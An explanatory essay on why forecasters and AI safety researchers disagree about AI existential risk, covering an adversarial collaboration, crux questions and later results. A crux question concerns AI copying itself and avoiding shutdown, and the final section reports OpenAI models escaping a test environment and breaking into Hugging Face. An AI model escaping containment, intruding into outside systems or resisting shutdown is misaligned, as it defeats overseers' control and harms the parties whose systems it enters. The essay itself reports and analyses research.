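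Forecasters' failure to change their minds after debate is puzzling because disagreement is itself evidence. If a forecaster respects a colleague's judgement as much as their own, and the colleague has seen the same arguments and reached a much higher estimate, the forecaster should probably raise theirs somewhat. People who refuse to adjust their estimates must either distrust the other side's judgement or think they know something it has missed.

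Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation: when nobody will check a forecast for decades, people can seek evidence for what they already believe without fear of embarrassment. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others would be. The first finding could also have an innocent explanation, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it surpasses people would make ordinary forecasts for the years before that.

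Critics blamed the tournament's design. One participant noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and another said discussion faded over the months. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and extinction.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

The institute therefore tried again with fewer people and more help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and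 its staff recommended some of the concerned participants.

The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments well.

The two groups still disagreed. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The definition of existential catastrophe covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which helps to explain the sceptics' low figures. But the groups also differed widely on a milder outcome, AI killing more than 60% of people within five years. The sceptics' median for that was 1%,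 and the concerned group's was 32%.

Even the concerned group's small shift had little to do with the sceptics. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like it came from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

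Small shifts in belief are common in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported changing their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

The 22 participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the danger. The table gives median answers for some of them. Before considering these events, the typical concerned participant put the risk at about 25% and the typical sceptic at about 0.1%.

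| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens (%) | Concerned: risk if it does (%) | Sceptics: chance it happens (%) | Sceptics: risk if it does (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20 | 6 | 3 | 0.1 |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30 | 28 | 5 | 1 |
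| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5 | 40 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0.1 |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25 | 25 | 10 | 0.1 |

Each side would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. If the alignment researchers became much less worried, so would the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not move at all. One sceptic saw no reason to update later on the views of people who think so differently and whose arguments had failed to convince so far. Giving more weight to trusted experts may be sensible, since one who changes their mind has probably seen something new. But it also means that neither side's experts can do much to persuade the other side.

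The question about METR brought the two sides closer together than any other question, but only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair, whom they call Yael (concerned) and Blake (sceptical). Yael put the risk at 22.9% and Blake at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 points.

- If METR finds the dangerous abilities, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5% and Blake's to 0.22%. The gap grows to about 30 points.
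- If METR does not find them by the end of 2030, Yael's falls to 19.4% and Blake's hardly changes. The gap shrinks to about 19 points.

Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%, for a combined estimate of about 22%. Weighted by that figure, the two outcomes give an expected gap of a little under 22 points, about one point less than before. On the study's logarithmic measure, the disagreement shrinks by about 5%.

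At Yael's odds of 31.5%, the expected gap would not shrink. People who reason consistently cannot expect evidence to move them in a particular direction, because if they did, they should have moved already. For the same reason, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot believe there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* acknowledges that no single question was likely to close a gap this wide. If people agreed that one question would decide the matter, they would already disagree less.

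### The long run and the starting point

The two groups expected similar technology. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow. The typical concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, while the typical sceptic expected this in 2450.

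The sceptics thought a few important tasks might need people for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also expected robots to lag behind software. They gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but not use it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%.

The groups came closer to agreeing when the survey covered a thousand years and included severe harm short of extinction, such as AI halving the population or making most people miserable.

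| When AI first causes such an outcome | Concerned (%) | Sceptics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35 | 7.6 |
| 2100–2200 | 3 | 12 |
| 2200–3023 | 1 | 20 |
| Never in this period | 60 | 70 |

These are medians, so the columns need not add up to 100%. They suggest that many sceptics doubted the timing more than the danger. Timing matters a great deal to a funder, because a society that has two centuries can wait for better tools. But 7.6% before 2100 hardly seems negligible. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity. Such people could support safety research even if they never agreed with the concerned group about the odds.

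The groups also started from different ideas of what is normal. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is very hard. The concerned group thought of the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Each side therefore asked the other to prove its case.

Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on whether people start by listing what must go wrong for extinction or what must go right for survival. A sceptic might say that extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, which makes the risk about 3%. A worried person might say that survival requires five things to go right, each with a 90% chance, which makes the risk about 41% even though each step is likely to succeed. Evidence about the next few years will change some of these probabilities, but it will not settle which list to start with.

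The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with many steps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned group's failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign that its argument is too weak. Another reader thought the group had to rely on such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. The forecasting records are less decisive than the first reader suggests, because most of them come from questions about world politics that were resolved within two years.

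### What has happened since

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3 | 21.4 |
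| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2 | 25 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

This seems to give limited support to the people who were more worried. Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, partly because both groups overestimated clean energy technology and the experts did so by more. Participants' accuracy was also almost unrelated to how much long-run risk they saw. The comparison used the risk estimates people gave in the tournament, so it cannot show whether anyone revised them after seeing the results.

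Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions remain open until 2030. In October 2026 METR's reviewers still thought that Anthropic's models posed little risk mainly because their capabilities were limited. That is some way from a finding that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The sceptics had said that this kind of real-world demonstration would move them more than theory, but it does not meet the conditions of the METR question, which also requires that AI be able to replicate and resist being switched off. The project's last forecasts date from May 2023, before any of these events.

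AI's recent successes in mathematics probably would not have changed either group's estimates of the risk much. When the project asked participants about AI solving new mathematical problems, the typical sceptic put the risk at 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it did not. The typical concerned participant's estimate was slightly lower if it happened.

One of the tournament's remaining questions is whether Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. A month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.
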